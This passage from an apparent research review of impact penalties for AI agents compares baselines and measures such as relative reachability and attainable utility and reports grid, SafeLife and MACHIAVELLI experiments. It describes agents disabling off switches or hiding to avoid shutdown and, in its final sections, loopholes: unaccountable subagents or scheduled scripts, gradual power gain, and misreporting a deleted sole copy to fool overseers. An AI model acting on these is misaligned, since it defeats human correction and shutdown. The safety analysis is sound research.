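The one-step comparison gives a difference of only 1, because an agent that idles now could still disable the switch a moment later. In the experiment, Turner and colleagues' agent without simulated futures failed this test.

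Looking ahead requires a model that predicts the results of inaction, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect one. Looking ahead can also make sensible actions look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jumping agent. In the simulated future, the agent does nothing after leaving the ground, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty includes a fall that wouldn't really happen. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy, instead of inaction, after the action.

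### Doing nothing at the wheel

A cleaning robot can usually do nothing without causing harm, but a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. With a stepwise baseline, a driving agent would compare each of its actions with a crash, so it would get no penalty for any effect that the crash would also have caused. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, that effect is spilling coffee in the car.

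Comparing the world with one where the agent had done nothing since the start doesn't always help. If the agent took over from a human driver at full speed, the car would crash in that world too. The designer could choose a better default, such as following the road, but that requires knowledge of the particular task, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties can work for tasks that need continuous control.

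In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argued that the baseline doesn't have to be safe or sensible. It is meant to filter out outcomes that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to prevent them. This argument is convincing for the sushi example, since somebody would have eaten the sushi anyway, but less so for the car example, where the crash would happen only because the agent stopped driving.

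Turner suggested in an online discussion that designers could train a simple policy that behaves normally and use it as the baseline instead of doing nothing. Researchers still commonly leave the choice of baseline to the designer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically but assumes that someone has chosen a single baseline action.

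### Repairs that the agent no longer makes

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had changed their minds about the stepwise baseline. It removes every incentive for offsetting, but people often want an agent to undo what it has done. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and unless it closes the door again, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With simulated futures, the agent pays for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because that is what would happen if it then stood still. It doesn't get this payment back by closing the door. Suppose the broken vase costs 10 points and closing the door takes 1 point of effort. The total costs are then:

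| Baseline | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction at this step | 10 | 11 |
| Inaction since the start | 10 | 1 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent does better by leaving the door open. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never left the house, the vase is intact there, and closing the door is clearly worth the effort.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination and then continues at a constant speed by default. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so braking doesn't reduce the agent's penalty and may even increase it, because braking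 departs from the default.

Armstrong replied that such an agent is inconsistent over time. Before opening the front door, it would pay for a door that closes by itself, since this would remove the predicted damage. But once outside, it wouldn't make the small effort to close an ordinary door by hand.

### Leaving achievements to the task reward

According to Vika, whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should close the door after opening it, because opening it is only a means of getting to the shop. It should leave the vase where it is after saving it from the belt, because saving the vase is the task. Neither inaction baseline distinguishes these cases, since inaction since the start encourages the agent to undo both effects and stepwise inaction encourages it to undo neither.

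Her preferred solution is to compare with inaction since the start and use the task reward to protect the agent's achievements. The agent could earn 3 points for every step on which the vase is safe, instead of 50 points once for taking it off the belt. With 15 steps left and a penalty of 1 point per step, leaving the vase alone earns $15 \times (3-1) = 30$. Breaking it after three steps earns only 6. She thinks relying on the reward is reasonable because designers find it easier to describe what a task should achieve than to list everything it shouldn't disturb.

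Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore side effects that arise after the task is done. Many tasks have no moment of completion, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

If the reward can't do this, Vika suggests restarting the simulated inaction each time the agent earns a task reward. Once the vase is off the belt, the new baseline contains an intact vase, and the agent gains nothing by breaking it. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent also earned small rewards for progress, such as for opening the front door, each would restart the baseline, and the agent would again have no reason to close the door.

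Using inaction since the start as the baseline also has a practical drawback, because the agent has to know how many steps have passed to find the right state for comparison. Standard reinforcement learning is simplest when rewards depend only on the current situation and action. Vika proposes either comparing with one randomly chosen moment of the simulated inaction or calculating a single penalty at the start for the agent's whole plan.

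Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tested a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, together with a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, adding the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. They also proved that their method gives no incentive to interfere, but the proof covers only environments without chance events. The experiments measured interference and side effects but not offsetting, the known weakness of this baseline.

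Lindner and colleagues would instead change the baseline to use the causal idea from the house example. The agent could undo its effects, except those that follow from reaching the goal. It could close the front door, but it couldn't put the vase back on the belt or keep the owner out of the house. This requires a causal model of the environment and a task with a definite goal. Lindner and colleagues didn't know how to extend the idea to tasks the agent never finishes, such as keeping a server's disk from filling up.

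## Measuring how far the world has been changed

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, the penalty also needs a measure of how far the world has deviated from it. The measure should be low when an agent walks across a room and high when it breaks a vase on the way, without the designer having to list vases as something to protect.

### Counting what has changed

The simplest rule counts the features that differ between the two worlds. On the shared server, the features might be the names and contents of all the files. An agent that adds a prefix to the names of 10,000 images changes 10,000 features, and one command can change them back. An agent that deletes a colleague's only copy of a results file changes one feature, which nobody can restore. By this count, the renaming is 10,000 times worse than the deletion. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli,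 2020) similarly points out that a penalty on changed features doesn't distinguish between moving a box and wedging it permanently in a corner.

Weighting the features solves part of the problem. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables and penalizes every other variable's distance from its starting value. It divides each variable's weight by the variable's largest possible change, so with a penalty strength of 10, each variable adds between 0 and 10 points to the penalty, whatever its units. But somebody still has to supply the list of variables, and the penalty for a given change is the same whether or not the agent can reverse it.

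### What the agent can still reach

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring what the agent can still bring about. They define the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

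A designer could penalize the agent when it can no longer reach the baseline state. This penalty, $1 - R(s;s')$, is at its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible action, such as breaking an egg, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage after that action.

*Relative reachability* compares the reachability of every state, not only the baseline:

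$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\left(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\right)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state and $|S|$ is the number of possible states. The penalty is the average, over all states $x$, of how much harder $x$ is to reach from $s$ than from $s'$. States that are easier to reach from $s$ count as 0.

### Two cells and a vase

A toy world with four states shows how the formula works. An agent stands in the left or right of two cells. From either cell, it can move to the other or break a vase, and each action takes one step. The agent starts on the left with the vase intact, the baseline is to stay there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The table gives the reachability of each state after each choice.

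| State to reach | Agent stays | Agent moves right | Agent breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, vase intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Right, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent moves right, the two states on the left become slightly harder to reach, by 0.1 and 0.09. The penalty is

$$\frac{0.1 + 0 + 0.09 + 0}{4} = 0.0475$$

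If it breaks the vase, it loses both states with an intact vase, and the penalty is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.475$$

The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore ten times the penalty for moving, although each action changes exactly one feature. With $\gamma = 1$, the number of steps no longer matters. The penalty for moving is 0, because the agent can move back, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5.

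The measure does respond to the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. Take a hundred vases, ignore the agent's position and set $\gamma = 1$. After the agent has broken $k$ of them, it can reach only the arrangements in which those $k$ are broken, which is a share of $2^{-k}$ of the total. The penalty is

$$1 - 2^{-k}$$

so the first vase costs 0.5, the second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. An agent that has broken ten vases has little reason to spare the other ninety. Weights might help. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

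The relative reachability formula compares states one by one, so it penalizes losses that a penalty on lost *empowerment* can miss. Empowerment, an older quantity, measures an agent's control over its future as the mutual information between its actions and what happens next. If an agent on the sushi conveyor belt loses the ability to reach one state but gains the ability to reach another, its empowerment can stay the same. Relative reachability counts the lost state and ignores the new one.

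### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which have nothing to do with the task, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as

$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\right|$$

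where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of auxiliary reward functions and $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued $r$ alone.

The argument for this measure starts from the fact that the designer doesn't know the correct reward function, the one that includes everything the designer cares about. Breaking an expensive factory machine makes it harder to produce almost anything with it, so the damage probably hinders the correct goal along with many others. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. If it does, the first mistake causes no permanent damage, and the designer can fix the reward and try again. The argument depends on whether abilities rise and fall together across goals, which is an empirical question.

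With one goal for each state, worth 1 on arrival, the two-cell world gives figures close to those for relative reachability. Now the gains count too. Moving right makes two states harder to reach and two states easier by the same amounts, and the penalty doubles to 0.095. Breaking the vase costs

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.09}{4} = 0.5225$$

| Measure | Agent moves right | Agent breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|
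| Features changed | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| Attainable utility | 0.095 | 0.5225 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is now only 5.5 times the penalty for moving. Counting gains makes the harmless action's penalty relatively larger, so there must be some other reason to count them.

### Why an agent should pay for gains

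Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses because they want the designer to remain able to correct the agent. Suppose that an agent will be shut down unless it acts, for example by hiding somewhere in the factory. If it does nothing, it can no longer pursue any goal, so hiding increases its ability to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty that counts only losses would be zero for hiding, whereas a penalty on absolute changes would be very large.

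In an experiment with an off switch and a baseline of inaction since the start, Krakovna and colleagues found the pattern this argument predicts. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. But the result depends on how the designer models a shutdown. It didn't hold in another environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

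Penalizing gains also discourages useful work, which often creates new possibilities. If the agent on the shared server installed a new disk, everybody could store more, and the penalty would rise.

### Setting the size of the penalty

The values of auxiliary goals have arbitrary units, since doubling a reward function doubles every value without changing what the agent should do. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the total change by the agent's total ability under the no-op $\varnothing$:

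$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

In the two-cell world, the total ability is $1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.61$. The penalty is then $0.38\lambda/3.61 \approx 0.105\lambda$ for moving right and $2.09\lambda/3.61 \approx 0.579\lambda$ for breaking the vase.

The division also helps with the hundred vases. Each breakage halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach, so with one goal per arrangement and no discounting, the penalty for breaking any vase, including the last, is $0.5\lambda$.

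Actions that the agent can easily reverse cost little. If an auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.996$ and $k = 5$, this is about 5, while an irreversible action can change the value by up to 250.

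The scaling gives $\lambda$ an upper limit in tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal. Once the episode is over, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the fraction equals 1. If the goal is worth 1 point, the agent gets $1 - \lambda$ for reaching it, so it never reaches the goal when $\lambda > 1$. A designer can start with a high value, at which the agent achieves nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. This is safer than starting low, though the agent may still become harmful before it becomes useful.

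### Tests in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a grid where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. Even the push to the right is irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back and can't restore the exact starting state. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every move.

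Scores ranged from 0 for the corner to 1 for the best behaviour. An agent without a penalty scored 0. Every agent penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline also scored 0, because both paths received the maximum penalty. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to 1 with every baseline. These scores are averages over 20 runs, with the same generous choice of penalty strength as in the sushi and vase tests.

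Turner and colleagues used five grids, each with a different temptation:

- a crate that the shortest path pushes into a corner,
- a person pacing across the agent's path,
- the off switch from the earlier example, which the agent can disable,
- a vase that the agent rescues from a conveyor belt and might then put back,
- and a pallet moving towards a person, which the agent has no reason to stop.

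The main agent had 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. It planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The other agents in the table, except the one without a penalty, had the same model and planning horizon.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
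| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The five tests compare whole designs rather than the two measures alone. Relative reachability failed the rescued-vase test because it used a different baseline, and it failed the off-switch test because it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used the baseline and absolute differences from their own method.

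More surprisingly, five random reward functions were enough for good behaviour in the crate grid. If abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of reward functions before one happened to discourage pushing crates into corners. The small number needed supports the argument about unknown goals, at least in worlds where a wedged crate interferes with nearly every goal.

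### Rewarding possible later tasks

Both measures look somewhat improvised. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure from the simple assumption that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. For example, if the agent breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase if someone asks it to tomorrow.

Their *future task* method pays the agent a bonus for keeping such tasks achievable. After every step, the current task might end and a new one might begin, and the new task is to reach some state $i$, drawn at random with probability $F(i)$. The bonus is

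$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

where $V_i(s)$ is the reachability of state $i$ from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, which is the chance that it ends at this step.

In this basic form, the bonus encourages interference. Consider a world with two states, in which the default is to go from the first to the second and there is no way back. An agent that stays in the first can still take on either task, so it earns more. Krakovna and colleagues show that it has a reason to stay whenever

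$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

where 0 and 1 are the tasks of reaching the first and the second state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent lets the default happen only if the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first. The person at the end of the sushi belt would go hungry under almost any choice of $F$.

To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent, which starts the later task from the baseline state. The real agent gets the reward for a task only when both have reached the goal. Whichever arrives first has to wait. In a world without chance events, the value of a task becomes the smaller of the two reachabilities:

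$$V_i(s,s') = \min\left(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\right)$$

If the sushi is gone in the baseline world, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

In the two-cell world, the average value of the four tasks is 0.9025 if the agent stays where it is. If it moves right, the smaller values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.81, which average 0.855. If it breaks the vase, they are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.81, which average 0.4275. The loss is 0.0475 for moving right and 0.475 for breaking the vase, exactly the penalties under relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same incentives in any deterministic world. The new method therefore mainly adds a justification and a way to handle chance.

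They tested it in four kinds of grid: the sushi restaurant, a vase in the agent's path, the box, and a puzzle in which the agent collects coins among boxes that it can push against walls. Each coin disappears when collected, so the puzzle can't be solved without irreversible actions. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode in the last three grids. The "exact" agents stored a separate value for each pair of states they had encountered, while the "network" agents estimated the values with a small neural network.

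| Bonus | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For future tasks, network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The researchers chose $\beta$ more realistically than in 2018, taking the highest value at which the agent still did its task. A designer can find that value without using a hidden score for side effects.

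The last row suggests that the network agents become worse at avoiding side effects as the problem grows. They caused 12% of the unpenalized agent's side effects in the first grid, 22% in the second, 27% in the third and 35% in the fourth. The exact method did not have this problem, but it was already impossible to use with three boxes. Relative reachability also scales poorly because it needs a value for every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs.

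### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a larger test built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a live cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that stay stable, oscillate or spread unpredictably. The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells.

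Other cells have no effect on the agent's reward. Green patterns are fragile and stay damaged, while yellow ones grow back because *spawners* keep producing new cells at random. A single altered cell can change the whole future of a board, so Wainwright and Eckersley average where cells are alive over 1,000 further steps instead of comparing two final states. They do this for the board after the agent has acted and for the same board without the agent. The side-effect score is the least amount of moving, adding and removing cells that would turn one average pattern into the other.

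The first agents were trained only to earn points. They became efficient, but after some early improvement, further training didn't make them any safer. Other agents received a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. The results below are averages over 100 fixed levels, and both kinds of damage are given as a share of the largest possible amount.

| Removal task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Green damage | Yellow damage |
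|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | |
| Without spawners | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | |
| With spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On still boards, the penalty brought a modest improvement with a modest drawback. On boards with spawners, it slightly reduced damage to the green patterns but greatly increased damage to the yellow ones, for which a score of about 0.1 is only measurement noise. New yellow cells differ from the start of the episode, so the agent kept destroying them, and its average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. This is the same interference as in the sushi restaurant, on a much larger board. A stronger penalty prevented the damage, but only because the agent did almost nothing.

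In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit, past fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones. Without a penalty, it reached the exit in 64% of attempts. A penalty of 0.1 per cell reduced this to 6.7%, and the damage to green patterns didn't fall. The agent had no memory and easily walked in circles, so some of this failure may be due to its design. Each row of results comes from a single trained agent.

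### One learned goal

A board of this size has billions of possible states, so random reward functions of the kind that worked in small grids would take far too long to learn. In their 2020 test of attainable utility on SafeLife, Turner and colleagues let a neural network produce the auxiliary goal:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. A network learns to compress each view into a single number from which it can roughly rebuild the view. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. Nobody chooses what it stands for.
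3. For a million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
4. For 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on its real task and pays for changing that amount, compared with doing nothing. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces the full penalty at once may simply learn to stand still.

Turner and colleagues compared the result with an agent that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty.

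| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

On the three boards without spawners, agents with the simple penalty on changed cells earned less reward than those using attainable utility with the learned goal, but did about as well or better on side effects. That isn't very surprising, since on a still board the number of changed cells is nearly the same as the hidden score. With spawners, agents with the simple penalty usually earned no reward, while the learned goal worked well. The comparison favours attainable utility where the world changes by itself, which is more realistic.

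I put limited weight on the exact percentages. The agents trained on eight boards at a time and were tested on the same boards. When every episode used a new board, side effects tended to increase, although even the worst version with the penalty did better than no penalty. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 27.8%, so the results depend a good deal on which boards the agent gets.

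It is also unclear why the method works. In the small grids, more auxiliary goals meant fewer side effects, but on SafeLife, one goal did well while four or eight did poorly. The researchers' only explanation was a suspicion that destroying a pattern reduces the value of almost any goal. In some cases the penalized agent also learned its real task faster than expected, so part of the benefit may come from an accidental training signal rather than from preserving options.

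### Larger systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on larger systems has kept the idea of a penalty but mostly not the original measures. *RLVP* (2026) combines a reward for the outcome with penalties for violations along the way that a program can verify. The designer has to define the violations, as Weld and Etzioni did in 1994. The method's central rule is never to train on the penalty alone. In a controlled comparison, agents without an outcome reward fell to zero task success in every run, because the surest way to avoid all violations is to do nothing useful. SafeLife agents failed in much the same way when the penalty was too strong.

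The full method in *RLVP* also rewards the agent for meeting a requirement, because the agent can learn only what not to do from a penalty. Training starts with some examples of compliant behaviour. Only this combination consistently gave high task success and almost no violations.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* starts explicitly from attainable utility preservation and adapts it to language models. Nobody can calculate how well a language-model agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, so the method uses scores from several other models, its *overseers*. Each overseer $q_i$ rates every available action $a$ and a cautious default $a_0$. The penalty is the total difference:

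$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value of $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. Suppose an action is worth 8 to the agent and the default is worth 3. If five overseers each rate the action 2 points away from the default, $\Delta$ is 10, and the agent switches to the default once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

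The designer doesn't have to guess $\lambda$. After each step, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of steps on which the designer will tolerate a violation, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment to $\lambda$. With both at 0.1, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a violation. Under the method's assumptions, the long-run violation rate can't exceed $\alpha$, even if an opponent picks the situations.

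Overman and Bayati tested their method on text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with one concern such as honesty or fairness. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
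|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and lost no reward. At the strictest, it earned only slightly more than an agent that always played safe. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, so its mistakes affect these rates. In a second test, on software engineering tasks, the method likewise kept the rate of sabotaged code close to the target.

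Controlling the rate of violations is unsuitable when a single violation would be catastrophic, and Overman and Bayati recommend other safeguards for such cases. The method also needs feedback on whether each step caused harm, though this feedback can be approximate or arrive after a limited delay.

The larger change is that the newer method's penalty depends on the overseers' opinions, while relative reachability and attainable utility depend on what the agent has done to its options, whether or not anybody notices. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the default, $\Delta$ is zero and no value of $\lambda$ will prevent the action. For example, an agent on the shared server that deleted the only copy of a folder and passed it off as a duplicate would receive no penalty, unless an overseer knew it was the only copy.

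## How an impact penalty can be satisfied while harm is done

An impact penalty is a formula, so an agent that searches for the highest score may find harmful plans with a low penalty, even if the penalty doesn't depend on anybody noticing the damage. The small test grids contained few such plans. Taylor and colleagues point out that more capable systems are better at finding loopholes in their training, so success in a grid is weak evidence about an agent with many more options.

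### A helper whose actions do not count

In February 2020 Armstrong described a loophole in the attainable-utility penalty. The penalty measures how well the agent itself could pursue the auxiliary goals. If the agent builds a second agent, or *subagent*, the penalty counts the subagent's abilities only to the extent that the first agent could use them.

Suppose a robot earns reward when any robot presses a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to have a robot press a red button, which is eight steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its ability to achieve this goal is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. It now assembles a second robot from nearby parts and gives it two rules:

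- If the first robot heads for the red button, take yourself apart.
- Otherwise, do whatever earns the most reward on the main task.

The penalty calculation assumes that the first robot abandons its task and goes to the red button. In that case the second robot takes itself apart, so the first robot's ability is still 0.43 and building the second robot incurs no penalty. In reality, the first robot stands still after building the second. Standing still never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline, because that is what the baseline assumes the robot does. The second robot is then free to gain far more power than the penalty would have allowed the first.

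The trick works only if the first robot gives up control. If the second robot obeyed orders and stood one step from the red button, the first could have the button pressed in one step. Its ability would rise to 0.9, and the penalty would include the increase of 0.47. The penalty is therefore lower for helpers that the agent can't command, which are probably more dangerous than obedient ones.

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start closes only part of the loophole. The subagent must then keep the first robot's ability near its starting level, which limits what it can do. In one of Armstrong's examples, the first robot must take a 28-step detour to avoid going too near the red button. A subagent can take the direct 9-step route because its distance from the button doesn't count toward the penalty. Building the subagent is worthwhile if construction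 takes fewer than 19 steps. *Appendix*, a supplement to this analysis, adds that a powerful subagent has many ways to keep the penalty low.

A designer could also count the subagent's abilities, but would need a rule for what qualifies as a subagent. A boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button does the same job as a simple machine, and nobody can calculate how well the boulder could achieve the goal of pressing the red one. Counting everybody's abilities would avoid this difficulty, but the agent would then be penalized whenever a person became better at an auxiliary goal, so it would have a reason to hold people back.

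The best reply is that Armstrong's general proof treats building the subagent as a single action. In practice, a half-finished robot that the agent could still reprogram would increase the agent's ability and trigger the penalty. The agent must therefore make the robot's program permanent before the robot can move. Armstrong thought this part of his argument was the most open to criticism, but he expected a very capable agent to manage it, since nobody had proved it impossible. Turner agreed that the subagent problem was real and called it the main open challenge for impact measures. Building a subagent may be easier for software agents. For example, the agent on the shared server could write a script with fixed rules and schedule it to run after the agent has stopped.

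### Large changes in small steps

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward for an action but does not prohibit the action. If deleting a file earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of 0.4, the agent gains 0.6 points each time and will keep deleting files until none are left.

The stepwise baseline also makes it cheap to gain power gradually. Suppose a resource 1,000 steps away would help with every auxiliary goal. The agent's attainable utility already allows for fetching it, so a step towards it only brings the benefit one step closer. With $\gamma = 0.996$, each step raises the agent's ability by about 0.4% compared with standing still. The scaled penalty is about $0.004\lambda$, roughly the same as for a step in the opposite direction. Over the whole journey, the agent's ability grows by a factor of

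$$\left(\frac{1}{0.996}\right)^{1000} \approx 55$$

but no single step incurs a large penalty. A baseline of inaction since the start would register the full increase, though it would also bring back the incentive for offsetting.

A limit on each action has a similar weakness. A rule against deleting more than ten files at once allows a thousand deletions of ten files each, so the limit would have to apply to the running total.

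### Damage after the horizon

If the penalty covers only the next nine steps, an agent is not penalized for a tank that begins to leak at the tenth. It may even reduce its penalty by delaying a leak that would otherwise start sooner. Giving distant steps less weight, instead of ignoring them, helps only a little. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.996$, damage 1,000 steps away counts for less than 2% of its full value.

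Looking further ahead makes chaotic environments harder to handle, because the agent is then penalized for the effects of its ordinary movements on the weather. Lindner and colleagues advise against giving the agent a less accurate model, since it also needs the model to foresee real damage. The penalty has to distinguish a slight change in the weather from a hurricane, which requires some measure of how much people mind each change.

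Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For example, an agent might run an arbitrary computer program and misbehave only if the program finishes. Predicting the behavior of every such agent would require predicting whether any given program will finish, which no general method can do. An overseer can still check a limited number of steps, but this gives no assurance about later ones.

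### Damage that the penalty does not register

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions are each worth 100 points. One releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 10 tonnes of harmless oxygen. Their scores are

$$100 - 2\lambda \quad\text{and}\quad 100 - 10\lambda$$

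The agent prefers the toxic reaction when $\lambda$ is above 0 and up to 50, and shuts the plant down when $\lambda$ exceeds 50. No value of $\lambda$ makes it choose the harmless reaction. The same kind of penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

A designer using attainable utility could choose auxiliary goals that depend on clean air and water. But the designer would then be listing what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing goals at random avoids this, but random goals protect people only if harm to people also reduces the agent's abilities. Breaking a machine probably reduces them, while poisoning a river that the agent never uses may not.

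A zero penalty doesn't mean the outcome is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact rather than to judge performance. If the baseline is doing nothing, and doing nothing would lead to disaster, an agent can match the baseline perfectly, receive no penalty, and let the disaster happen.

### Setting the weight

In a made-up example, an agent's choice depends heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$. The agent can do nothing, follow a safe plan with a reward of 10 and an impact of 4, or follow a harmful plan with a reward of 100 and an impact of 50.

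| $\lambda$ | Safe plan | Harmful plan | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $-2$ | $-50$ | Nothing |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | $-10$ | Safe plan |
| 1 | 6 | 50 | Harmful plan |

Starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful only partly solves the problem. A designer who lowers the weight from 5 to 3 to 1 skips the safe range, which lies between about 2 and 2.5. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can happen with any fixed step size, and cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the useful range may be very small.

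Lowering the penalty weight in smaller steps doesn't help if there is no range of weights at which the agent is useful but safe. If the harmful plan had a measured impact of 30, it would become worthwhile when the weight fell to about 3.3, before the safe plan does at 2.5. As the weight falls, the agent starts with whichever plan offers the most reward per unit of measured impact. Its first useful action is therefore safe only if harmful plans have a high enough measured impact relative to their reward. An agent may also become harmful at a previously safe weight if it later discovers a new plan.

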